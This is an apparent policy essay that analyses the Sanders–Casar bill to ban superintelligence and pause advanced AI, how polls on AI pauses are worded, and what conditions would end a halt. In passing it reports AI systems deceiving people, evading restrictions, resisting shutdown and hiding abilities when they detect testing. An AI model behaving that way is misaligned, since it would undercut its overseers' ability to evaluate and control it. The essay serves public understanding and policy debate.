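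A permanent ban fits the view that nobody can ever control a superintelligence. The pause fits a competence diagnosis, because it would end once the government had hired enough people and written rules, even if scientists had discovered nothing new. Someone can consistently support both if they believe that good regulators could manage today's AI but nobody could manage a superintelligence.

### What the bill would ban

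The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. One is an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities "across most domains". The other is an AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that met either definition would be illegal.

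Neither definition depends on whether people can control the system. An AI that could overthrow the government on a general's orders would be illegal even if it never disobeyed him, so a developer who solved the control problem would not be exempt. In remarks in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence more narrowly, as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". A ban limited to such systems would let developers build any superintelligence they could control.

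The first definition became narrower before the bill was introduced. In an early summary, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains, which would have covered AGI as well. The later version requires a system to exceed human performance, but the press release doesn't specify how many domains make up "most", or whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

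The ban also reaches systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of them. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five:

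- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The sponsors promised to ban systems with that ability when they announced the bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

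Dean Ball had objected to the *Statement on Superintelligence* partly because any legal definition would be hard to apply. The list gives regulators something they can already test for, like whether a model hacks computers. But it also covers dangers that don't depend on losing control, such as help with designing weapons.

### The pause and the new department

The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to impose extra duties rather than a halt. The pause would begin immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

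After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Advised by a board of experts, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These powers go well beyond those of New York's new office, which cannot reject a model for being dangerous.

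The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built illegally, which would work only if people could still destroy it. Someone who accepts the impossibility diagnosis would doubt that they could, and would rely on the ban on precursors to stop developers before they built one.

Since the pause depends on staffing, politicians could lengthen it without proving that AI had become more dangerous. Congress could do so by withholding the department's money. President Trump, who opposes any slowdown, would have to build up a regulator he doesn't want to end the pause. Because the condition doesn't require the rules to be good, the department could also hire its staff, adopt weak rules and let training resume while researchers still had no reliable method of alignment.

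People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the government dissolves them.

### Two models under the bill

Suppose a company wants to train a drug research model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold, and the model would have none of the six precursor characteristics. The company could not train it during the pause. After the pause, it could apply for a charter, submit its plan, train the model and ask for permission to release it.

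If tests of the finished model showed that it could also do most of the work of designing its successor, the company could not legally keep it, even on its own servers with no customers. This would still be true after the pause ended. The department might supervise the removal of the ability, and the company could presumably then apply for approval again. But proving that the ability was gone would be hard, because a model that can detect when it is being tested, as Astra often could, might hide it.

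The ban on precursors appears to apply however little computation a model takes to train. If so, it could cover models that fall below the pause's threshold as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress that MIRI cites, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only about 10²⁴ in two years, and the pause would no longer apply to it. The precursor ban would still make the model illegal if it could automate AI research.

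Advanced models with no precursor characteristic may be hard to find. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive people in the sense that it can bluff at poker or write a convincing scam email. If the department interpreted deception that broadly, the ban would cover nearly every advanced model, and ending the pause would allow very little. If it counted only models that mislead their own developers, many more could qualify for approval. Much of the bill's effect would therefore depend on how officials and courts interpret a few words in the list.

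### What "permanent" means in a statute

The ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, but Congress cannot stop a later Congress from repealing it. Repeal would take a majority in each house and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The ban on alcohol lasted less than 14 years even though it was part of the Constitution. An international agreement would make repeal diplomatically harder, but Congress can pass a law that overrides a treaty within the United States.

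The "permanent" ban on superintelligence would last until Congress lifted it. The department could end the pause by itself, but it could not lift the ban, even if every scientist agreed that alignment was solved. Congress could lift the ban without any such agreement, perhaps because it feared that China was about to build a superintelligence first.

A person who thinks alignment is solvable but far off can therefore support the ban and expect a future Congress to repeal it once the problem is solved. Some of the bill's supporters in the industry seem closer to this view than to the impossibility diagnosis. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer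 at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path and called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders came closest to the impossibility diagnosis when he said he wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". But he could mean systems that nobody can control yet. In the same statement he complained that AI companies' leaders admit they don't fully understand their technology, and called it irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. That argument for stopping the companies now would weaken if researchers came to understand the technology better.

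Sanders's Senate speech of 2 December also leaves open the possibility that AI smarter than people could be controlled. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he saw "a real possibility" of such AI escaping human control. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades, and Yoshua Bengio's warning that "we still don't know how" to make sure the machines won't turn against people. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he allowed that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress but said he would rather be "safe than sorry". This precautionary argument requires only a serious risk of losing control, not proof that control is impossible.

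Sanders also compared AI companies to manufacturers of unsafe toys and restaurants that make their customers ill. Casar had already said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". These comparisons support the pause and the licences better than the ban, because a health inspector closes a dirty restaurant only until its owner cleans the kitchen.

The sponsors also blame the developers. In their September announcement, they quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honour them. That was too sweeping, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work that summer. But each had decided for itself when to resume, and Casar told reporters that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in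 any other industry".

Other reasons for the ban would remain even if every AI obeyed its owners. Casar fears superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" as well as rogue AI. Sanders says that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. His December speech covered threats to jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy. He named the future of the human race as his greatest concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Neither sponsor argued in these remarks that control is impossible in principle.

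### Would it outlaw today's models?

The sponsors said in their press release that existing models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier developers already have.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible "medical breakthroughs". That is reassuring about smaller, specialised models, but it doesn't answer the objection about the most capable ones. The sponsors could reply that they want to stop models with these abilities. They would then have to defend an immediate ban on some current products, a much larger demand than a ban on a future superintelligence.

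People could dispute which products the wording covers. In early November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason grants that people could dispute whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that the word "automate" needs no such judgement. A defender of the bill could answer that automating the process means doing all of it. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

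Unclear wording matters more when the penalty is prison. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are generally reckless when they know of a substantial risk and ignore it, so an engineer who suspected that a model had a banned ability and kept training it might be guilty. There is a good reason to cover recklessness, however, because if only intentional violations counted, a company could protect its staff by not looking too closely at what its models could do.

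Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Competition with China

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

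The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Casar points to the agreements the United States reached during the Cold War. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

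The American pause would start immediately, but international negotiations could take years or fail, and MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up. Compliance would also be harder to verify than in Cold War arms control, because counting missiles from satellites is easier than finding out what software a data centre is running. An American halt would still remove some of the most advanced developers from the race, which is a benefit to anyone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it. But someone who thinks a careful developer could build it safely has reason to worry that the halt might hand the lead to a less careful one.

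### The bill after the November elections

The bill had little chance of passing in a Congress under Republican control. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both houses in November, which they did. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the new one. Trump could still veto it, and Democrats could not override him without Republican votes, even if they all supported the bill, which is much stricter than the speed limit Amodei proposes.

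Some Republican support is conceivable, since Sanders and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon both already oppose data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. Sanders also wants to "rally the American people" against AI companies' spending of tens of millions of dollars on the midterm campaigns.

Casar has begun to talk about a smaller bill. Early in November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and in an interview released on 11 November he called a "skinny bill" on RSI an important priority that might attract Republicans. He said Congress should not let RSI continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". Unlike the permanent ban on superintelligence, this proposal includes a condition for lifting the restriction, but he did not say how much control would be enough.

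## How poll questions on pauses and bans are worded

The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill before they introduced it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, with support at 72 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans. But these figures cover two proposals together, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, so they don't separate supporters who cared only about the pause from those who cared only about the ban.

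Many polls on halting AI have similar wording problems. Pollsters can build a diagnosis into a question by stating why AI is dangerous, naming a remedy, or setting a condition for ending a halt. They can also change the result by mentioning a downside of halting, such as falling behind China, or by leaving out the answer many people would have preferred.

### Slower than what?

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, had the pollster YouGov survey 1,001 American voters. The institute announced that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. It gave no figure for those content with the existing pace.

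Another pollster, Public First, did offer the option of keeping the same pace in 2023. According to a review by AI Impacts, 39 per cent wanted AI to continue at around the same pace, 33 per cent wanted to slow it down and 11 per cent wanted to accelerate it. Different people answered the two polls, so the extra option may not explain the whole 39-point gap in support for a slowdown. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports an intermediate result from a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, in which 49 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 30 per cent thought the pace was fine. The same article reports that when the AI Policy Institute asked a more detailed version of its question, support for slowing down stayed at 72 per cent but opposition rose from 8 to 15 per cent.

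The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which has no campaign on AI, published a newer poll on 8 October 2026. In that poll, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters included a middle answer and named no remedy, so the 64 per cent is a fairer measure of unease than the 72 per cent.

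Asking whether AI is developing too fast doesn't reveal what people are uneasy about. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could call the pace too fast without having an opinion on whether people can control a superintelligence.

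CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet they preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted it stopped completely.

### Questions that supply the danger

People's reasons for wanting a slowdown may have little to do with control. In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos asked Americans to rate several risks without proposing any remedy. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that the share who saw a high risk was 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent for AI eliminating many jobs and 33 per cent for human extinction.

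Other pollsters have described the danger in the question. In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, reports that 63 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. It is hard to answer no to a question about only whether something *could* happen. The wording also does not specify whether a person or the AI itself would be to blame.

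The next question on the published list was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If the pollsters asked the questions in that order, respondents considered this requirement just after reading about nuclear weapons and blackmail.

In a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute combined a danger and a remedy in one statement. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 84 per cent agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. Respondents had no good way to say that the risk was small but Congress should keep watch, or that the risk was serious but Congress could do nothing about it.

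### Preventing or delaying superintelligence

One of the most quoted results comes from a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, conducted from 2 to 6 September 2023 with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 per cent said regulation should aim to "actively prevent AI superintelligence".

PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes the poll question as being about whether regulation should aim at "delaying" superintelligence, under a headline about preventing it from "ever" being achieved. The answer that the 63 per cent chose doesn't specify how long the delay should last. Delay makes sense to people who expect a solution, while permanent prevention fits the impossibility diagnosis better. The 63 per cent probably includes both groups.

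The institute also asked five different questions that included the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does. Vox reports that a majority rejected the argument each time. In one question, 67 per cent wanted to restrict how powerful models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China.

Three years later, most people in the CBS News poll thought America had to develop AI faster than China. Opinion may have changed in the meantime, but people can also want to beat China and still put safety first when they have to choose. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control.

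### Different conditions, similar support

On 14 April 2023, three weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. It did so to test whether a recent YouGov result would hold up under different wording. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 per cent of Americans would support a pause, 25 per cent would oppose it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent didn't know. YouGov had found 58 to 61 per cent in favour, depending on the framing. Rethink Priorities thought its "somewhat more neutral framing" might explain the 7 to 10 point gap, but it also surveyed a different sample, so wording may account for only part of the gap.

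In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". It did not mention that other experts disagree. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 36.1 per cent strongly favoured the pause, 30.6 per cent somewhat favoured it and 16.3 per cent opposed it. Like the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, this one would end once governments had done their job, which suits a competence diagnosis.

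That autumn, the Future of Life Institute found 64 per cent support for an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. That condition is scientific, so it fits the present-methods diagnosis. Verasight found 67 per cent support for a pause with a different condition. The samples and wording also differed in other ways, but the similar results suggest many people respond to the word "pause" and pay less attention to what would end the pause. A pollster could test this by giving each condition to a random half of the same sample.

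### What the 64 per cent adds together

The Future of Life Institute published a second, better-known figure from the same poll, 64 per cent. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the poll between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute released the results in the same week as the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

Respondents to the poll in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) read descriptions of "superhuman AI", which would greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals. They also rated six benefits and six risks of superhuman AI as reasons for or against developing it. Sixty-seven per cent thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it, and 66 per cent thought possible extinction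 was a good reason not to.

The 64 per cent is the sum of the first two rows for superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two shares separately and discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the corresponding shares for expert-level AI.

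| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollster called ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Adding the first two rows together gives the share of people who oppose building superhuman AI now. But the two groups would disagree once there was a convincing safety method. The 34 per cent could then support development, presumably along with the 16 per cent who already do. So the poll also suggests that about half of Americans could accept superhuman AI if it were safe.

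The total also doesn't show how opinion changes with the power of the system. Opposition to building the system now is only 7 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, but the share of respondents who would never build it is 13 points higher.

Even the 30 per cent figure does not measure how many Americans think control is impossible. Some people in that group may have moral objections or worry about who would own the machine. Others who do think control is impossible may have chosen the conditional answer because they expect the condition never to be met.

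The institute's headline figure of 73 per cent was for "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents rated this approach and the immediate pause separately, so they could support both. At least 37 per cent must have supported both, since the two shares add up to 137 per cent. The results therefore don't show which option people would choose if they could have only one.

### One ban against two alternatives

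The AI Policy Institute made voters choose in its June 2026 survey. The ban on offer would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe. The institute used practically the same wording for the ban each time but changed the alternative:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
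| Ban or regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Regulatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails. The gap was smaller for a ban on local data centres, which 57 per cent supported when the alternative was data centres without AI rules and 38 per cent supported when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Neither comparison was a randomised experiment, but both gaps are much larger than the survey's 4.2-point margin of error. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that support for the ban looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a call for prohibition.

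That conclusion is reasonable, but the guardrails option was unusually attractive. It would require every advanced model to have safeguards that stop people from using it to make bioweapons and stop it from "evading human control". This assumes that developers know how to build such safeguards, which MIRI and Stop AI deny. Voters were therefore choosing between a ban and regulation that they had good reason to think would work. A fairer option would have required companies to try to build the safeguards, without implying that they would succeed.

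The institute says it paired most policy options with their strongest objections, but the published wording of these three choices includes no argument against guardrails, such as that they could slow innovation. Support was often lower when the institute did include critics' arguments. For example, 59 per cent favoured government tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and 55 per cent favoured shared international standards after reading that China might carry on without restrictions. But those were different proposals, so the arguments may not explain the lower figures.

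In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", while 21 per cent preferred a ban to guardrails. These results can be consistent, because the ban would stop every system more powerful than today's, whereas the 82 per cent agreed only to wait before building something smarter than humans. Some respondents might also think guardrails would enforce the wait.

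Small changes in vocabulary may matter less than which alternatives a question offers. In an older American survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked if the technology needed careful management, and varied whether people read about "AI", "robots" or both. The term made no difference to the responses, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

### What campaigners do with the numbers

Stop AI cites the AI Policy Institute's 2023 polls to support a permanent ban. It reports that 72 per cent of respondents wanted a slowdown, 67 per cent would restrict models despite competition from China and, "most importantly", 63 per cent wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. It also cites a finding, reported earlier in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, that 82 per cent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Stop AI concludes that most of the public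 "already wants AI development to stop".

None of those results shows that. People who want a slower pace still want development to continue, and distrust of companies is a reason for outside regulation. The 63 per cent who favour preventing superintelligence come closest to Stop AI's demand, but the group would go much further by banning AGI and destroying existing models as capable as GPT-4.

PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of respondents support a pause. Such polls fit its demand better, because PauseAI also wants a halt that could end, but they don't show that people accept its particular conditions. In both cases the campaigners treat agreement with a broad question as support for a detailed plan. In an online discussion of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a commenter quoted the 64 per cent figure and called on supporters to "mobilise a critical mass of that majority".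 That could work for starting a ban, but the majority would split over whether to end it.

In a press release, the Future of Life Institute described the 64 per cent in its own poll as people who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. This left out that nearly half of them had said never, and made the result match the first condition in the institute's statement. In the same release, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible. His figure therefore includes the 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business processes, even though the race came about in roughly that way. It also includes everyone whose answer was ambiguous or missing.

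### Can people answer these questions?

Most people know little about advanced AI, and some poll answers are hard to take seriously. AI Impacts found three surveys in which 6, 10 and 22 per cent of respondents said AI was already smarter than humans, although the best models at the time still made elementary mistakes. A respondent who has never thought about superintelligence may agree with whatever sounds cautious.

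The AI Policy Institute (2023) explained that it had simplified a question about releasing models publicly because most people would not know what a model's "weights" are. Simpler wording makes a question easier to understand, but it can remove the distinction on which a policy depends. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) instead briefed respondents on two kinds of regulation before they answered, one that acts after a product has harmed someone and one that tries to prevent the harm. Answers given after a briefing are better informed, but they show what the public might think after learning more rather than what it thinks now.

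The Future of Life Institute also points out that knowledgeable people are more cautious. In its poll, 72 per cent of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do opposed building superhuman AI now, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. This is a good reply to the claim that opposition comes from ignorance, but the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Those facts are reasons to worry, so the test partly measured awareness of danger. Respondents who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI were more open to unrestricted development than the public as a whole.

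The sponsors' interests are a further reason for caution. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, which released the September 2023 poll, says the institute wants to "gauge and shape public opinion" and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also links to the full results. Publishing the wording lets critics check for bias, as it does with the 2026 guardrails question. The institute also argues that its findings don't depend on one phrase, since support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight framings. The Future of Life Institute has encouraged independent researchers to run more studies.

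Polls by Verasight, CBS News and the Associated Press-NORC Center, which do not campaign on the issue, have found much the same unease as polls sponsored by campaign groups. This makes it hard to dismiss public support for a slower pace as a result of who sponsored the polls. The evidence that a majority favours a permanent ban is much weaker, because the polls that come closest either do not specify how long the ban would last or combine it with something else.

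### Two questions that would separate the diagnoses

None of these questions asked directly whether people could ever control a superintelligence, given enough time and good institutions. A pollster who wanted to separate the impossibility diagnosis from the competence diagnosis could ask two questions, each with the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know":

1. Suppose scientists had all the time they needed, and careful companies and governments were in charge. Could people ever learn to keep AI that is far smarter than humans under control?
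2. Suppose scientists had already found a reliable way to keep such AI under control. Would you trust today's AI companies and governments to use it properly?

Anyone who answers no to the first question holds the impossibility diagnosis, whatever they think of today's companies. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second holds the competence diagnosis. Someone who answers yes to both, if worried at all, is worried only about the missing science. Bans, pauses and China don't appear in either question, so the pollster could ask about them afterwards and compare what each group demands.

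## What would end each halt: the conditions compared

People who agree to start a halt may disagree about when to end it, as the Future of Life Institute's poll on superhuman AI suggested. The proposals made since 2023 differ in the same way. Some include no condition for ending the halt. Others would end it on a set date, after a scientific finding, once an institution is working, or when the public consents.

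The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". A summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the pause letter of 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in support. Neither of those asked for a ban on building data centres, and the letter, the statement and the bill each set different conditions for ending a halt.

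| Type of condition | Halt | What would end it | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop AI's ban on AGI | Nothing | Nobody | The ban continues |
| None | Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Only repeal | A later Congress | The ban continues |
| Date | Pause letter of 2023 | At least six months, with safety protocols to be written meanwhile | The companies, or governments if they imposed the pause | Unclear, because six months was a minimum |
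| Date | Amodei's speed limit | 60 to 90 days | Nobody needs to, but an agency could extend the wait | The wait ends |
| Date | ControlAI's plan of 2024 | At least 20 years, while institutions and science develop | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scientific finding | MIRI's draft treaty | Suggested: a years-long record of success in alignment research and agreement that the methods work | The United States and China, by consensus | The halt continues |
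| Scientific finding | PauseAI's pause | Consensus or proof that people can build safe AI, plus democratic control | An international agency | The pause continues |
| Scientific finding | Existential Risk Observatory's treaty | Evidence that the risk is low enough | AI safety institutes | Training continues until an institute finds danger |
| Working institution | Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI | A new department with staff and rules | The federal government | The pause continues |
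| Working institution | Data centre moratorium | A law that protects the public from AI | Congress | The moratorium continues |
| Public consent | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Strong public buy-in, plus broad scientific consensus on safety | Not specified | The prohibition continues |

Most of these halts would continue unless someone decided to end them, so whoever can block that decision can prolong the halt. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China could do so. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for a review conference every three years, where all member countries could recommend amendments, but the Executive Council would not have to adopt them. A country that thought alignment had been solved could therefore make its case regularly but would have no vote on the decision.

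Small differences in wording can also change how long a halt lasts. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar wanted the pause to last until the new regulator was "up and running" and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. A later summary required the regulator to be fully staffed. A department can be up and running with a third of its posts empty, so the later wording could make the pause much longer. Even after the pause ended, the regulator could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

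### "Until proven safe" and "never"

Suppose nobody can ever make a superintelligence safe, and the people who judge safety never make mistakes. A ban "until proven safe" would then forbid exactly what a permanent ban forbids, because every developer who applied for permission would be refused.

The two bans would still differ in who could reopen the question. Under the first, a researcher who believed she had found a safe method could take her evidence to whoever ran the test, and they would have to examine it. Under the second, she would have to persuade a legislature to repeal the ban. The legislature could do so without any evidence of safety, so in this respect the second ban is less strict.

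An exit also gives companies a reason to pay for safety research during the halt, since success would let them build, and a reason to influence the judges. Someone who is certain that safety is impossible will see no value in the research and will worry about the influence, because they would consider every approval a mistake.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows how much depends on the test. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

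- *q* is the chance that safe superintelligence is achievable.
- *t* is the chance that a safe system passes the test.
- *f* is the chance that an unsafe system passes where safety is unachievable.
- *B* is the benefit of a safe superintelligence.
- *L* is the loss from an unsafe one.

Let a permanent ban be worth 0. A ban with an exit gains *B* if safety is achievable and a safe system passes, which has a chance of *qt*. It loses *L* if safety is unachievable and an unsafe system passes anyway, which has a chance of (1 − *q*)*f*. The exit is therefore worth

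*qtB* − (1 − *q*)*fL*.

It is worth having when this is above 0, or when *q* is greater than *fL* / (*tB* + *fL*). Let *B* be 1 and *L* be 100, so that a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as success is good, and let *t* be 0.8.

| Chance that an unsafe system passes (*f*) | The exit pays if *q* is above | Value of the exit if *q* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | +0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
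| 0.05 | 0.86 | −2.10 |

Suppose two people agree about the science, and both think there is an even chance that safe superintelligence is achievable. One trusts the testers to let through only one unsafe system in a thousand, so she should want a ban with an exit. The other thinks they would let through one in twenty, because companies would pressure them or because they wouldn't understand what they were testing, so she should prefer a permanent ban. Distrust of the testing institution can therefore be a reason to support a ban without an exit, even though such a ban looks like a sign of the impossibility diagnosis.

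Someone who does accept that diagnosis sets *q* at 0, so the exit is worth −*fL*. That is a loss if the test ever makes mistakes, but a very small one if the test is good enough. Such a person can sign the Future of Life Institute's statement with little expected loss if they trust scientists not to reach a false consensus.

Making the test better at recognising safe systems does much less to justify an exit than making it better at catching unsafe ones. If *f* is 0.05, raising *t* to 1, so that every safe system passes, only lowers the threshold for *q* from 0.86 to 0.83.

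The model leaves out a good deal. For example, it assumes that no unsafe system passes the test if safety is achievable, but a careless company might get one through even when a careful company could have built a safe system. If *g* is the chance of that, the first part of the formula becomes *q*(*tB* − *gL*). When *g* is 0.01, the part in brackets is 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, so the exit would lose on average even if *q* were 1. Someone certain that safe superintelligence was achievable could therefore support a permanent ban because of a 1 per cent chance that an unsafe one would be approved.

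The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If developers submitted 50 unsafe systems, each with an independent 0.001 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 0.049. Even if repeated attempts made it certain that a safe system would eventually pass, the exit would be worthwhile only when *q* was above about 0.83, compared with 0.11 for one attempt. A regulator who lets companies adjust a failed system and try again therefore needs a much better test than one who judges a single system. The calculation for repeated attempts is too pessimistic if the test makes the same mistakes each time, because a system similar to one already rejected would probably be rejected again.

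The model also oversimplifies by valuing a permanent ban at 0. The ban is worth much less than 0 if secret developers would probably build an unsafe superintelligence despite it. In that case, an exit might be better if it persuaded some of them to submit their work for testing. A legislature might also repeal the ban. The model keeps *q* fixed, but research during a halt could show that safety is easier or harder than people thought, and a ban with no exit makes that knowledge less useful.

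### Three earlier halts

Governments and scientists have halted research or industry before, and three cases show how different conditions work in practice.

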